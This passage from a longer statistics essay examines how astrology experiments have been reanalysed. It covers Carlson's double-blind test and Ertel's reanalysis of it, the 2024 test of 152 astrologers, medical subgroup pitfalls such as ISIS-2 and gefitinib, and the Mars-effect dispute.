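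This calculation is slightly unfair to the astrologers, because it counts the two charts with no second choice as misses. Each of the 114 fully ranked charts must have had the correct profile in first, second or third place, and the published counts for those places (40, 46 and 28) add up to exactly 114. All 40 correct first choices therefore came from fully ranked charts, and the first choice was wrong on the other two. Leaving out the incomplete charts is reasonable, because the astrologers could not have known whether they were right when they stopped. On the remaining 114, they had 86 hits against 76 expected, and the p-value falls to about 0.03.

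Those two charts move the result across the conventional 0.05 threshold, but not across Carlson's threshold of 2.5 standard deviations. To reach his, the astrologers needed 91 hits on 116 charts or 89 on 114.

Ertel handles the incomplete charts inconsistently. He counts them as failures when he tests the hits, as 86 out of 116, but as successes when he tests the misses, as 28 out of 116, and finds significantly fewer than chance would produce. If he had counted them as failures both times, there would have been 30 misses. He also first reports the result as "marginally significant", but in the conclusion counts it among "at least two significant test results".

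Carlson did address the combined test, though briefly. He argued that if the astrologers had placed the correct profile first or second more often than chance, they would have placed it third less often. Since the number of third places was consistent with chance by his standard, he concluded that they had failed the combined test as well. McRitchie (2011), an astrologer who has defended Ertel's reanalysis in several articles, says in *Support for Astrology from the Carlson Double-blind Experiment* that this argument ignores the announced criterion and reaches a false conclusion.

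Carlson's shortcut was arithmetically sound. On a fully ranked chart, a profile that is not third must be first or second, so 28 third places when 38 were expected is the same result as 86 first or second places when 76 were expected. Both are 2.0 standard deviations from chance. Carlson therefore ran the equivalent of the test he had promised and applied the threshold he had promised. But he reported the result poorly. He never printed the combined count, and he wrote that the astrologers "were unable" to choose the correct profile first or second at a significant level, which many readers would take to mean that they had no ability. It would have been more accurate to report "86 hits, 76 expected, 2.0 standard deviations, below our threshold of 2.5".

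The combined test was planned, which counts strongly in favour of its result, but it was one of several planned tests. The first-choice test gives a p-value of about 0.43. A Bonferroni correction for just these two tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither 0.054 nor 0.03 is below that.

The pattern of hits is also a little odd. Of the ten extra hits on the 114 charts, two are first places and eight are second places. An astrologer with some real skill would normally put the correct profile first more often than second. Astrologers might be able only to rule out the worst fit, but nobody had predicted this. Two other reasonable tests give weaker results than the combined test. One checks whether the correct profile tended to be ranked higher, counting first as better than second, and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The other checks whether the three places were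 equally common and gives 0.11. Neither was in the plan, so they can't replace the combined test, but they show how much the result depends on treating a second place as equal to a first.

### The ratings from 1 to 10

Ertel's second analysis uses the ratings, which Carlson had analysed separately for first, second and third choices. Within each group, Carlson tested whether profiles with higher ratings were more likely to be correct, and he found no clear trend. He says he had fixed this method before studying the data.

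Ertel argues that splitting up the ratings this way was a mistake. He quotes Carlson's unpublished instructions, which told the astrologers to rate all three profiles before ranking them, so in his view the ratings were a separate test. Currey (2011), another astrologer, makes the same complaint in *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?*. He says that Carlson imported the results of one test into another and so disguised a result that favoured the astrologers.

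They have a point, because the ratings of first choices alone can show only whether the astrologers were right more often when they were more confident, not whether correct profiles got higher ratings than incorrect ones, which is the more obvious question. Ertel combined all the ratings and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree that runs from −1 to 1. He found a weak positive relationship between a profile's rating and whether it was correct (tau = 0.088, one-sided p = 0.037).

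The p-value of 0.037 is less reliable than it looks because Ertel did not have the original data and read the numbers off Carlson's published bar charts. He counted 306 ratings, 99 of them for correct profiles. Carlson's text mentions 320 ratings, and his table shows 114 correct profiles. The largest gap is in the second choices, with 46 correct profiles in the table and 38 in the bar chart. Ertel suggests that some astrologers completed the rankings but not the ratings. That may be so, but the p-value could easily rise above 0.05 if the missing ratings turned up.

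The ratings are also not independent of one another, because the same astrologer gave all three ratings for each chart and only one of the three profiles can be correct. Ertel treated the 306 ratings as independent. The proper method would compare ratings only within each chart, which requires the original answer sheets. A rough calculation from Ertel's own readings gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on how much the astrologers differed in how generously they rated profiles overall.

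Carlson's 1988 review describes a more serious case of the same problem, in a test that astrologers often cite as a model. The psychologist Vernon Clark gave thirty astrologers the same ten pairs of charts and asked them to tell people with high IQs from people with cerebral palsy. They averaged almost six correct out of ten. But if astrologers follow similar rules, they will tend to make the same choices, and a single rule that fits the ten pairs by chance can look like thirty independent successes.

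The share of correct profiles also does not rise steadily with the rating. By Ertel's readings, 24% of the profiles rated 1 to 4 were correct, as were 39% of those rated 5 to 8, but only 26% of the 19 profiles rated 9 or 10. Ertel thinks a few astrologers may have given extreme ratings out of habit. With so few profiles, the drop could also be due to chance.

Ertel calls the ratings a replication of the combined result because rating and ranking are different methods. This is his weakest claim. The same astrologers judged the same profiles against the same charts in one sitting, and their ratings largely determined their rankings. First choices had an average rating of 7.4, second choices 5.3 and third choices 2.7. If luck put too many correct profiles in the top two places, it would also have raised the ratings of correct profiles. The two p-values are nearly the same evidence reported twice,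 so they can't be combined like the results of five separate studies.

McRitchie (2023) still describes Ertel's work as a "pro-replication" and adds a new regression by Currey on the same data, with a correlation of 0.57. This is much larger than Ertel's 0.088, but it isn't more evidence, because both come from the same answers. Correlations often rise when an analyst averages the data first. In Ertel's table, for instance, the ordinary correlation between a profile's rating and whether it was correct is about 0.10 across the 306 individual ratings. It rises to 0.38 if you use the percentage correct at each of the ten rating levels instead.

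The sceptical blog post *A Muddled Defense of Astrology* (2015), a reply to Currey's website, discusses another astrological dataset and makes the general point that a replication requires fresh data, so finding the same effect again in part of the old data does not count.

### The control group that did better than the test group

In another part of Carlson's study, volunteers tried to recognise themselves in personality descriptions that the astrologers had written from natal charts. Each of the 83 people in the test group received their own description and two others, and chose the one that fit best. Each of the 94 people in the control group received the same three descriptions as a test subject born under the same sun sign. None of the three was the control subject's own, so choosing the test subject's description counted as correct.

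| Group | Correct description first | Second | Third | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test (83) | 28 | 33 | 22 | 73% |
| Control (94) | 42 | 34 | 18 | 81% |

The test group's first choices were right 34% of the time, about what guessing would give. The control group chose the "correct" description 45% of the time, 2.34 standard deviations above chance, even though that description was of someone else. Carlson noted that this result was below his threshold and attributed it to chance.

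But Carlson overlooked a larger anomaly in his own table. The control group ranked the "correct" description third only 18 times, when guessing would have produced 31. That is 2.9 standard deviations below chance, which is beyond his threshold, yet he described all these results as consistent with chance. Anyone who combines first and second choices for the astrologers should do the same for the control group. The study's largest departure from chance is then in a group where astrology could not have caused it. This may well be luck, given how many groups and ranks there are to check. If so, luck produced a larger deviation than the one Ertel takes as evidence of astrological skill.

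Joseph Vidmar, whose 2008 review of the experiment drew Ertel's attention to it, suspected that Carlson had accidentally swapped the two groups. Ertel and McRitchie both mention this idea and call it unverifiable speculation. Even if the groups were swapped, comparing them with each other would still give a null result. Ertel rightly criticises Carlson for testing each group against chance instead of making this comparison, which is what a control group is for. In Ertel's own comparison of first and second choices, the control group is ahead by 1.17 standard deviations (two-sided p = 0.24). Correcting swapped labels would put the test group ahead by the same amount.

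Carlson did not count this part of the study against astrology. He had also asked the volunteers to pick out their own CPI profiles from sets of three, and 25 of 56 succeeded (45%), hardly more than the 42% in a control group that had not been given their own. If people can't recognise an accurate profile of themselves, their failure to recognise an astrologer's description is weak evidence against astrology. But in 1988 he added that the volunteers' poor performance undermines one of the astrologers' reasons for confidence, which is that clients say their readings fit.

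### The ratings that Carlson threw away

Carlson also made a late decision to reject some of his data. Each astrological description had five sections, on temperament, relationships, education, career and current situation, and the volunteers rated and ranked each section separately. When Carlson opened the first few envelopes, he saw that people who preferred one description overall had also preferred nearly all of its sections. He concluded that they were not judging the sections independently, so he rejected all the section data and reported no results from it.

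McRitchie has a good case for objecting to this. Carlson's concern was reasonable, since someone who likes the first paragraph of a description may read the rest more kindly. It also had nothing to do with which description was correct, so it doesn't obviously favour either side. But Carlson made the choice after seeing some of the answers, and readers can't check what effect it had. If an astrologer had opened a few envelopes and then discarded a whole set of ratings, sceptics would have wanted to see them. A milder remedy would have been to average the five ratings and treat each volunteer as one observation. Carlson could also have published the numbers with a warning.

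### Objections to the design

Much of the astrologers' case concerns the experiment itself. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, co-author of a book on the scientific evidence for astrology, published a critique in 1986. As Ertel and McRitchie report it, he thought the CPI's scales arbitrary, said only trained users should interpret them, and complained that Carlson had not told the astrologers each volunteer's sex, although the CPI scores men and women against different norms. Ertel adds that because the profiles were drawn at random, the three in some sets were very alike. He quotes Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer who withdrew for this reason and said Carlson had followed none of her suggestions. Ertel would also have preferred the astrologers to choose between two profiles rather than among three.

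Carlson's report answers some of this. His advisers picked the CPI, recommended astrologers who knew it, approved the design and made their 50% prediction knowing the design. He also sent every astrologer a guide to interpreting the scales. He withheld the volunteers' sex because an astrologer who knew it could have eliminated profiles that looked typical of the other sex. That risk was real, but he could have avoided it by using three profiles of the same sex and telling the astrologers which sex it was. Carlson's and Hamilton's accounts of how far he listened to astrologers can't both be complete, and nothing published resolves the difference.

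If all these objections are right, the test could have missed a real ability, which makes the null result less informative but doesn't make the positive results any stronger. The probability of getting at least 86 hits by guessing is the same whether the profiles were easy to tell apart or nearly identical. The test's difficulty therefore doesn't support McRitchie's argument that it is "extraordinary" for astrologers to have got significant results in such an unfair test.

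Ertel and McRitchie also object to the threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, since social scientists normally accept 1.64 on a one-sided test. Carlson took his threshold from physics, where he says sceptics often ask for it before accepting a surprising effect. He said he had set it in advance, and he applied it in both directions. Readers can judge a p-value of 0.03 or 0.054 by a different standard, but it is misleading to say that the astrologers passed Carlson's test on his own criteria, because the threshold was one of them.

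Researchers who summarise many studies must also decide whether to count first choices alone or first and second choices together. The astrology website article *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology* accuses Dean, a former astrologer turned critic, of misreporting Carlson's study in a pooled analysis. Dean's list gives the study an effect size of 0.017, while Ertel's figure is 0.15. The smaller number can be explained by a formula in *Overviews*, a chapter of the sceptical book *Understanding Astrology*, which divides the number of hits above chance by the maximum possible number above chance. For first choices, this gives (40 − 38.7) ÷ (116 − 38.7) = 0.017. For first and second choices on the 114 charts, it gives (86 − 76) ÷ (114 − 76) = 0.26, though the chapter recommends a further adjustment when the chance rate is not 50%. So Dean's figure accurately summarises the first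 choices, while the astrologers want a summary of first and second choices combined.

Carlson could have prevented this argument by naming a primary outcome. He planned a first-choice test, a combined test and an analysis of the ratings, but did not specify which would decide the question if their results conflicted. The first-choice test has the better claim to be primary because it is the only one for which the astrologers made a prediction, but Carlson's plan did not rule out relying on the combined test instead.

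### Which parts were corrections

Ertel's combined count is the first of the four kinds of reanalysis in the previous section, an announced analysis that the original report left out or, in this case, gave only as its complement. It corrects the impression that the astrologers' choices were exactly what guessing would produce, but it does not reverse the result, because 86 hits fall short of the planned threshold and the astrologers still missed their 50% prediction by a wide margin. His comparison of the test group with the control group, which is what the control group was for, is also a correction and leaves the result null.

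Replacing the threshold of 2.5 standard deviations with 1.64 after the counts were public was not a correction. The pooled ratings are harder to classify. Ertel had a good reason, independent of the result, to prefer them to Carlson's three separate graphs. But he chose the method 24 years after the study appeared, used incomplete data, and could have handled the ratings in other ways. The pooled ratings are best treated as a reason to run another test. Ertel is more cautious than some of his readers. He says the results are not enough to verify astrology but make Carlson's negative verdict untenable. "Untenable" is too strong for the verdict on the 50% claim, but fair for the verdict that the astrologers had no ability at all.

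Later experiments have not settled what the combined count means, because none of those that McRitchie reviews repeated Carlson's matching task. In 1990, McGrew and McFall asked six astrologers to match 23 charts to 23 sets of photographs, test results and life histories. The astrologers did no better than chance, but McRitchie calls the task virtually impossible. In 2008, Wyman and Vyse had 52 volunteers try to recognise themselves, using a simpler personality questionnaire than the CPI. The volunteers could pick out their own questionnaire profiles but not their own astrological descriptions, which partly addresses the problem that had stopped Carlson from drawing a conclusion. But a computer program produced the descriptions, so the experiment did not test astrologers.

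In a direct repeat of the matching task, researchers would name "first or second" as the primary outcome before anyone saw an answer, and they would need a much larger sample. If astrologers really place the correct profile in the top two 75% of the time, as they did on Carlson's 114 fully ranked charts, a new test would need about 430 charts to have a 90% chance of passing Carlson's threshold. The true figure is probably lower, as with the coin-toss volunteer's afternoon score, so the test would probably need even more charts.

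## Finding an effect in a subgroup: the 2024 test of 152 astrologers

Carlson's 116 charts were too few to detect a modest skill. A much larger matching test followed in 2024. Its main result was null, but the researchers later looked separately at 17 professional astrologers and found they had scored better than chance (p = 0.003).

The test came from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. Its researchers had already reported that sun signs, such as Leo or Pisces, could not predict any of 37 facts about people's lives. Astrologers replied that serious practitioners read the whole natal chart. In response, Greenberg and Ferretti designed this test with advice from six astrologers. They describe it in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (2024).

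### The main result

The test had 12 multiple-choice questions. Each one described a real person, using that person's answers to 43 questions on topics such as personality, upbringing and luck. Greenberg and Ferretti chose the 43 questions by asking astrologers what they would want to know. Participants then tried to pick the person's natal chart from a set of five. The other four were decoys based on random places and on random dates and times in the person's birth year. Someone guessing would get 20% right, or 2.4 out of 12 on average.

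Of the 328 participants, 152 counted as astrologers because they had some experience of astrology and predicted before starting that they would get at least three questions right. They averaged 2.49 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.29 to 2.70 (one-sided p = 0.197).

This null result is more informative than Carlson's. The top of the interval, 2.70 correct answers, corresponds to a hit rate of 22.5%. If the astrologers' true hit rate had been even 23%, a one-sided test on this many answers would have detected it more than 90% of the time, provided the answers were independent. Greenberg and Ferretti say that an average of four correct answers would have been substantial evidence for astrology.

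They had also offered $1,000 to the first person to get at least 11 right, and a quarter of those with astrological experience expected to win it. Nobody scored more than 5. Even if all 152 had guessed, about three would normally have scored 6 or more.

### Schools of astrology and levels of experience

Participants ticked the schools of astrology they had experience with, and Greenberg and Ferretti compared the scores for each of the 20 schools with chance. The 29 people with experience of Hellenistic astrology, which draws on ancient Greek methods, did best, averaging 2.9 correct answers (one-sided p = 0.0178). But a Bonferroni correction for the 20 tests raises this p-value to 0.356.

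Even without the correction, the schools show little sign of differing. Their averages range from 1.6, for ten people with experience of Egyptian astrology, to 2.9 for the Hellenistic group. With groups of these sizes, guessing alone would produce about that much variation. Partial pooling would therefore move the Hellenistic average most of the way to the overall average of 2.49.

Scores did not rise with experience either, although confidence did:

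| Self-described experience | Number of astrologers | Average they thought they got right | Average they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 52 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Experienced amateur | 47 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Between amateur and expert | 38 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Expert but not world-class | 10 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| World-class expert | 5 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The five self-described world-class experts agreed with each other more than any other group did, but had the lowest average score. Pairs of them chose the same chart 28% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random choices. They may have been applying similar rules that did not work.

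### The 17 verified professionals

Greenberg and Ferretti were then asked to look only at astrologers whose professional status they could confirm. They found 17 who sold astrological services, had published a book on astrology, had taught it at an astrology school, or had "other strong evidence of professional involvement". These 17 averaged 3.29 correct answers, a hit rate of 27.4%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.003.

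Looking at professional status is sensible because amateurs may lack the skill being tested, and Carlson also recruited respected astrologers. But Greenberg and Ferretti made this comparison after the main result was null, and say they wanted to see the best case for astrology in their data. The last criterion leaves some room for judgement, and they do not say whether the people who checked credentials knew the scores. They urge caution and do not regard the result as much evidence of skill.

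A shorter summary by Clearer Thinking leaves out the 17 professionals and concludes that the study is evidence "astrology simply doesn't work". A post-hoc result shouldn't get equal prominence with the main one, but people who read only the summary would not know that any group had beaten chance.

The first check is to compare the professionals with everyone else. The 152 astrologers gave about 378 correct answers in total, 56 of them from the professionals. The other 135 astrologers averaged about 2.39 correct answers each, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The gap of 0.90 between the two groups' averages is about 2.5 standard deviations if all the answers are independent, so the professionals' result passes this check.

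However, Greenberg and Ferretti could not confirm the status of the other 135, some of whom may well be professionals. If professionals had real skill, those among the 135 should have raised the group's average above chance, and there is no sign of that. The 15 people who called themselves experts or world-class experts did not do well either, averaging about 2.5. At least two of the 17 verified professionals must have rated themselves below expert level.

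The second check is whether stronger credentials went with higher scores. Six of the 17 had done something like writing a book on astrology or teaching at an astrological institution. They averaged 2.83, which means the other 11 averaged 3.55. If professional skill explained the result, the six should probably have done better than the 11. But the six answered only 72 questions between them, and the gap is about one standard deviation, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

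### Seventeen people answering the same 12 questions

A more serious problem is that the calculation behind the p-value of 0.003 assumes the 17 professionals' answers were independent. They all judged the same 12 people, and many had probably learned similar rules. Suppose one of the 12 describes herself as impulsive, and her real chart has features that textbooks associate with impulsiveness. Several astrologers may choose that chart for the same reason, so one coincidence produces several correct answers. With another person, the same rules may lead them all to a decoy. Over hundreds of people these coincidences would roughly cancel out, but over 12 they may not. Vernon Clark's test of thirty astrologers had the same weakness.

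The professionals gave 17 × 12 = 204 answers, of which 56 were correct. Guessing would give 40.8 correct answers on average. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 204 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 5.71, so 56 is 2.66 standard deviations above chance.

Now suppose that two professionals' correctness on the same question has a correlation of *r*. Each answer is then related to 16 others, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 + 16*r*. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore matter a lot:

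| Correlation between two astrologers on a question | Standard deviations above chance | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.66 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 1.98 | 0.024 |
| 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.05 |

These correlations are illustrative, because Greenberg and Ferretti did not publish an agreement rate for the 17, but the rates they did publish give some idea of what is plausible. If the charts contain no useful information, two astrologers who choose the same chart will both be right one time in five, so the correlation is the agreement rate minus 0.2, divided by 0.8. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to agreeing 24% of the time, and one of 0.10 to 28%.

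Among people with some experience of astrology, agreement was between 21% and 23% at four of the five experience levels, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.01 to 0.04. The five world-class experts, who made up the remaining level, agreed about 28% of the time. The professionals' result would still be about 2.4 standard deviations above chance if they agreed with each other only 21% of the time, but it would be borderline if they agreed as often as the world-class experts.

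We can also treat the 12 questions as the sample instead of the 17 astrologers, which avoids assuming a correlation. On each of three questions, 8 of the 17 professionals (47%) were right, for a total of 24 of their 56 correct answers. On the other nine, they got 32 out of 153 right (21%). Any set of scores looks worse without its best three questions, so this comparison alone proves little. But it shows that the number of correct answers varied a good deal from question to question.

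On average, 4.67 of the 17 professionals got each question right, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. Greenberg and Ferretti did not report separate counts for the other nine questions. If those counts were as similar as possible, a one-sided t-test on the 12 questions would give a p-value of about 0.03, and more uneven counts would give a higher one. The professionals' p-value would therefore be at least roughly ten times 0.003, even before adjusting for the fact that the group was chosen after the main result.

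Comparing the professionals with the other 135 removes part of this problem, because everyone answered the same questions. If a real chart was unusually easy to guess, both groups would have benefited. The comparison can't remove coincidences that favour rules only professionals use.

### How medical researchers judge subgroups

A drug may really work better in some patients than in others, so doctors can't ignore subgroups. But trials usually record dozens of facts about each patient, any of which can define a subgroup. Medical researchers have developed several rules for judging subgroup findings. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes the ICEMAN checklist, which includes whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether a test for interaction makes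 chance an unlikely explanation.

An interaction test checks whether the effect differs between two subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately does not show this, because a treatment can be significant in one group and not in the other just because the second group is smaller. The interaction test divides the difference between the two estimates by the standard deviation of that difference, as in the comparison of the 17 professionals with the other 135. Readers can often calculate it from published figures. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* describes reviewers who calculated an interaction test whenever a trial report lacked one.

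Ignoring this rule can hide a real effect. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 report on aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain. The trial had 585 patients, and its subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women. Only 179 of the patients were women, too few to show that aspirin failed to help them. On the basis of that analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

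An interaction test is not enough if researchers choose the subgroups after looking at the results. The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given a placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be.

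| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. The investigators had looked at all 12 signs and combined the two with the least promising results.

Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for Libras and Geminis (standard deviation 13 percentage points) and to lower them by 28% for everyone else (standard deviation 5). The gap of 37 points is more than 2.5 standard deviations, so this absurd finding would pass a simple interaction test. The gap between the professional astrologers and the rest is about as large in standard deviations. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and the investigators chose theirs after seeing the data on deaths.

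Peto suggests that researchers who have a good reason to expect a difference should name one subgroup analysis in advance and predict its direction. He has much less trust in plans that list several. Otherwise, he thinks the overall result is usually a better guide to a treatment's effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own result. Partial pooling follows the same reasoning. For the astrologers, this means the best estimate for the professionals is between 2.49 and 3.29, and probably closer to 2.49, since no other grouping showed a convincing difference.

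He acknowledges that his advice has a drawback. Subgroup analyses are so insensitive that they often miss real and important differences. If a few astrologers did have some skill, an analysis that gave most weight to the overall average would tend to hide it.

### Counting the subgroups and testing them again

Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, deliberately looked for false findings. They randomly split all 10.7 million adults in Ontario into two halves. In the first half, they went through the most common diagnoses for emergency or urgent hospital admission. For each diagnosis, they tested the star sign with the highest admission rate against the other 11 signs combined. They stopped when every sign had at least two diagnoses with p below 0.05.

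This took 223 diagnoses, of which 72 (32%) gave a significant result. That is far more than 5% because Austin and colleagues always tested the sign with the highest rate. If each of the 12 signs has a 2.5% chance of being significantly high, about a quarter of diagnoses will have at least one such sign. Some apparent effects were large. Scorpios, for instance, were 80% more likely than other people to be hospitalised with lymphoid leukaemia.

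Austin and colleagues then took two diagnoses for each sign and tested these 24 associations in the other half of the population. The only two that remained significant were gastrointestinal bleeding in Leos (p = 0.0447 in the abstract, 0.0483 in the text) and upper arm fractures in Sagittarians (p = 0.0123 or 0.0125).

The Leo result held up in more than five million new people, but that isn't enough to show it is real, because 24 independent tests have a 70.8% chance of producing at least one false positive. To keep that chance at 5%, each p-value would have to be below 0.00213, and neither of the two significant results met that threshold. A replication is most convincing when it tests one prediction, and one that tests 24 needs its own correction for multiple testing.

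By the same logic, the strength of the professionals' result depends on how many groups Greenberg and Ferretti examined. They reported averages for 27 groups: 20 schools, five levels of experience, the 17 professionals and the six with stronger credentials. Correcting for this by multiplying 0.003 by 27 gives about 0.08, a rough figure because the groups overlap and a different count would also be defensible. An astrologer could fairly reply that she had only ever cared about professionals, in which case Rubin's argument would support using no correction. But the announcement that opened the study, Clearer Thinking's *We're launching a scientific test of astrology and anyone can participate*, does not single out professionals or any other subgroup, and her reply would not address the shared questions.

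Naming a subgroup in advance helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the finding will be replicated. Austin and colleagues describe PRAISE, a trial of the drug amlodipine for heart failure. The main result was null, but the plan had named a subgroup of patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, and in them the drug seemed to reduce serious events (p = 0.04) and deaths (p < 0.001). The investigators ran a second trial in such patients, PRAISE-2, and found no effect on either, even though the original subgroup finding had a smaller p-value than the professional astrologers' result.

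### A subgroup finding that held up

The lung cancer drug gefitinib is a rare case in which a subgroup effect turned out to be real after a null result. In the ISEL trial, median survival was 5.6 months on gefitinib and 5.1 months on a placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.89 (p = 0.087), a null result. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports that doctors in North America largely stopped using the drug for patients whose tumours had not been tested for a particular mutation.

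But two subgroups in ISEL had done better. The hazard ratio was 0.67 for people who had never smoked (p = 0.012) and 0.66 for people of Asian origin (p = 0.01). The investigators had planned both analyses. These p-values are weaker evidence than the astrologers' 0.003, and on the numbers alone it would have been reasonable to expect the effects to disappear in a new trial, as the subgroup effect in PRAISE did.

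However, two research teams had found in 2004 that patients who responded well to gefitinib had mutations in the gene for EGFR, the protein that the drug blocks. This suggested why the drug might work in some patients and not in others, and laboratories could test this explanation by examining tumours.

In 2006, researchers began a new trial, IPASS, in East Asian patients with lung adenocarcinoma who had smoked little or not at all. According to *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy*, it compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the hazard ratio was 0.741 (0.651–0.845) in favour of gefitinib. HealthDay's *Gefitinib Outperforms Combo Therapy in Lung Cancer Trial* reported that after a year, the cancer had not progressed in 24.9% of the gefitinib group, against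 6.7% of the chemotherapy group.

IPASS also showed that ancestry and smoking were only rough signs of who would benefit from gefitinib. In the 261 patients known to have the mutation, the hazard ratio was 0.48. In the 176 known not to have it, *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma* reports a ratio of 2.85, so they did much worse on gefitinib than on chemotherapy. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports p < 0.001 for the interaction test.

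IPASS confirms that gefitinib helps a group of patients whose benefit the null result in ISEL had obscured. A null trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit in every subgroup. IPASS is not a perfect replication of ISEL, because it used a different comparison treatment and a different primary outcome, and its patients had not been treated before. The finding was believable because it was supported by a planned analysis, a mechanism that others could check and a new trial, none of which so far supports the finding about professional astrologers.

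### What a follow-up would need

Greenberg and Ferretti call the professionals' score the most promising result of the study and encourage others to follow it up. They recommend recruiting only verified professionals, making the new study large enough to detect a hit rate of about 27%, and asking the astrologers to identify many more than 12 people. Each astrologer could then judge only some of those people, or choose between fewer charts for each one.

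If all the answers were independent, a follow-up would need about 310 of them to have a 90% chance of detecting a true hit rate of 27% with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Twenty-six professionals answering 12 questions each would be enough. But 27% is probably too optimistic, since the professionals were singled out because they had scored well. For a true rate of 24%, the study would need about 900 answers.

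Recruiting more astrologers would not solve the problem of shared questions. Suppose that all the astrologers answer the same 12 questions and that the correlation between any two astrologers' results is 0.10. Even with an unlimited number of astrologers, the group's hit rate would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. A true hit rate of 27% would then be, on average, only 1.9 standard deviations above chance. With 120 questions instead of 12, each about a different person, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.2 points.

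The analysis plan would also need to define who counts as a professional and name a primary outcome. Someone who can't see the scores should check the astrologers' credentials.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a follow-up, or a reanalysis of the anonymised data that Greenberg and Ferretti released. The original test is still open to anyone who wants to try it. A course page, *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people?*, adapts the study as an example for students and links to the dataset.

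## Changing which cases count: the dispute over Mars and sports champions

A follow-up to the 2024 test would need to define "professional astrologer" before anyone saw the scores. In the long dispute over Mars and sports champions, researchers had not settled beforehand who counted as a champion. Both sides argued over the definition, and both regrouped the athletes after seeing the results.

### Gauquelin's claim

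The French psychologist Michel Gauquelin and his wife Françoise collected the birth times of thousands of eminent people. Most of his tests of astrology, including those of zodiac signs, gave null results. But he reported that certain planets tended to be in particular parts of the sky when eminent people were born. The best-known example is the Mars effect. Gauquelin divided the daily path of Mars into 12 sectors and said that sports champions were born unusually often when Mars was in one of two "key sectors", just after it rises or just after it reaches its highest point. We can call births with Mars in either sector "Mars births".

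Two sectors out of 12 is 16.7%, but the true chance rate is slightly higher because Mars is often near the sun in the sky and more babies are born in the early morning than in the evening. *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?* (Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu, 1997), a history of the dispute by three sceptics, puts it at 17.17%. Gauquelin found 452 Mars births among 2,088 champions, or 21.65%. That is 5.4 standard deviations above chance, which luck can't plausibly explain, so either the effect was real or something had gone wrong in collecting the data.

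Gauquelin also said that the effect grows with an athlete's eminence and disappears among ordinary athletes. This gave him a reason to leave them out, but it made the claim hard to test, because after any null result he could say that the athletes had not been good enough.

It also gave a biased researcher an easy way to produce the effect. Suppose Mars makes no difference and 170 of 1,000 athletes are Mars births. Of the 1,000, 400 are clearly champions, 400 are clearly not, and 200 are borderline. Each group has 17% Mars births, so the borderline group has 34. If the researcher counts those 34 as champions and the other 166 as minor athletes, the champions' rate rises from 17% to 23.5% (102 out of 434), without his changing any data or misclassifying anyone whose status was clear.

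If Mars affected only champions, about 17% of minor athletes should have been born with Mars in a key sector. Only 68 of 566 (12%) were, which indicates that Gauquelin's choice of who counted as a champion was biased.

### Belgian footballers with 20 caps

The Comité Para, a Belgian sceptics' group, made the first outside check and found 119 Mars births among 535 champions (22.2%). Gauquelin called this a replication, but the committee said he had miscalculated the chance rate. The sample was also not entirely new, since 205 of the champions had appeared in his 1955 book.

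Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu later raised another problem, the selection of Belgian footballers. Data were available for 119, but the test included only the 43 who had played for Belgium at least 20 times. About 21% of those 43 were Mars births, compared with 12% of the other 76. Nobody knows how the committee and Gauquelin chose the 20-match minimum, and Gauquelin may already have known the footballers' Mars positions.

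Twenty caps is a sensible standard, but so is 10 or 30, and someone who had seen the Mars positions could have picked whichever best supported their claim. But the cut-off does not explain the Belgian result. The percentages imply nine Mars births in each group of footballers. Adding the 76 omitted players would lower the overall rate from 22.2% to 20.9%, and the excess from 3.1 standard deviations to 2.5. The cut-off matters more as a reason to doubt how the rest of the list was made.

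### How sceptics split the Zelen test

In 1976 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed settling the argument about the chance rate by comparing champions with ordinary people born at about the same times and places. He worked with the astronomer George Abell and the philosopher Paul Kurtz, who chaired CSICOP, an American sceptics' organisation.

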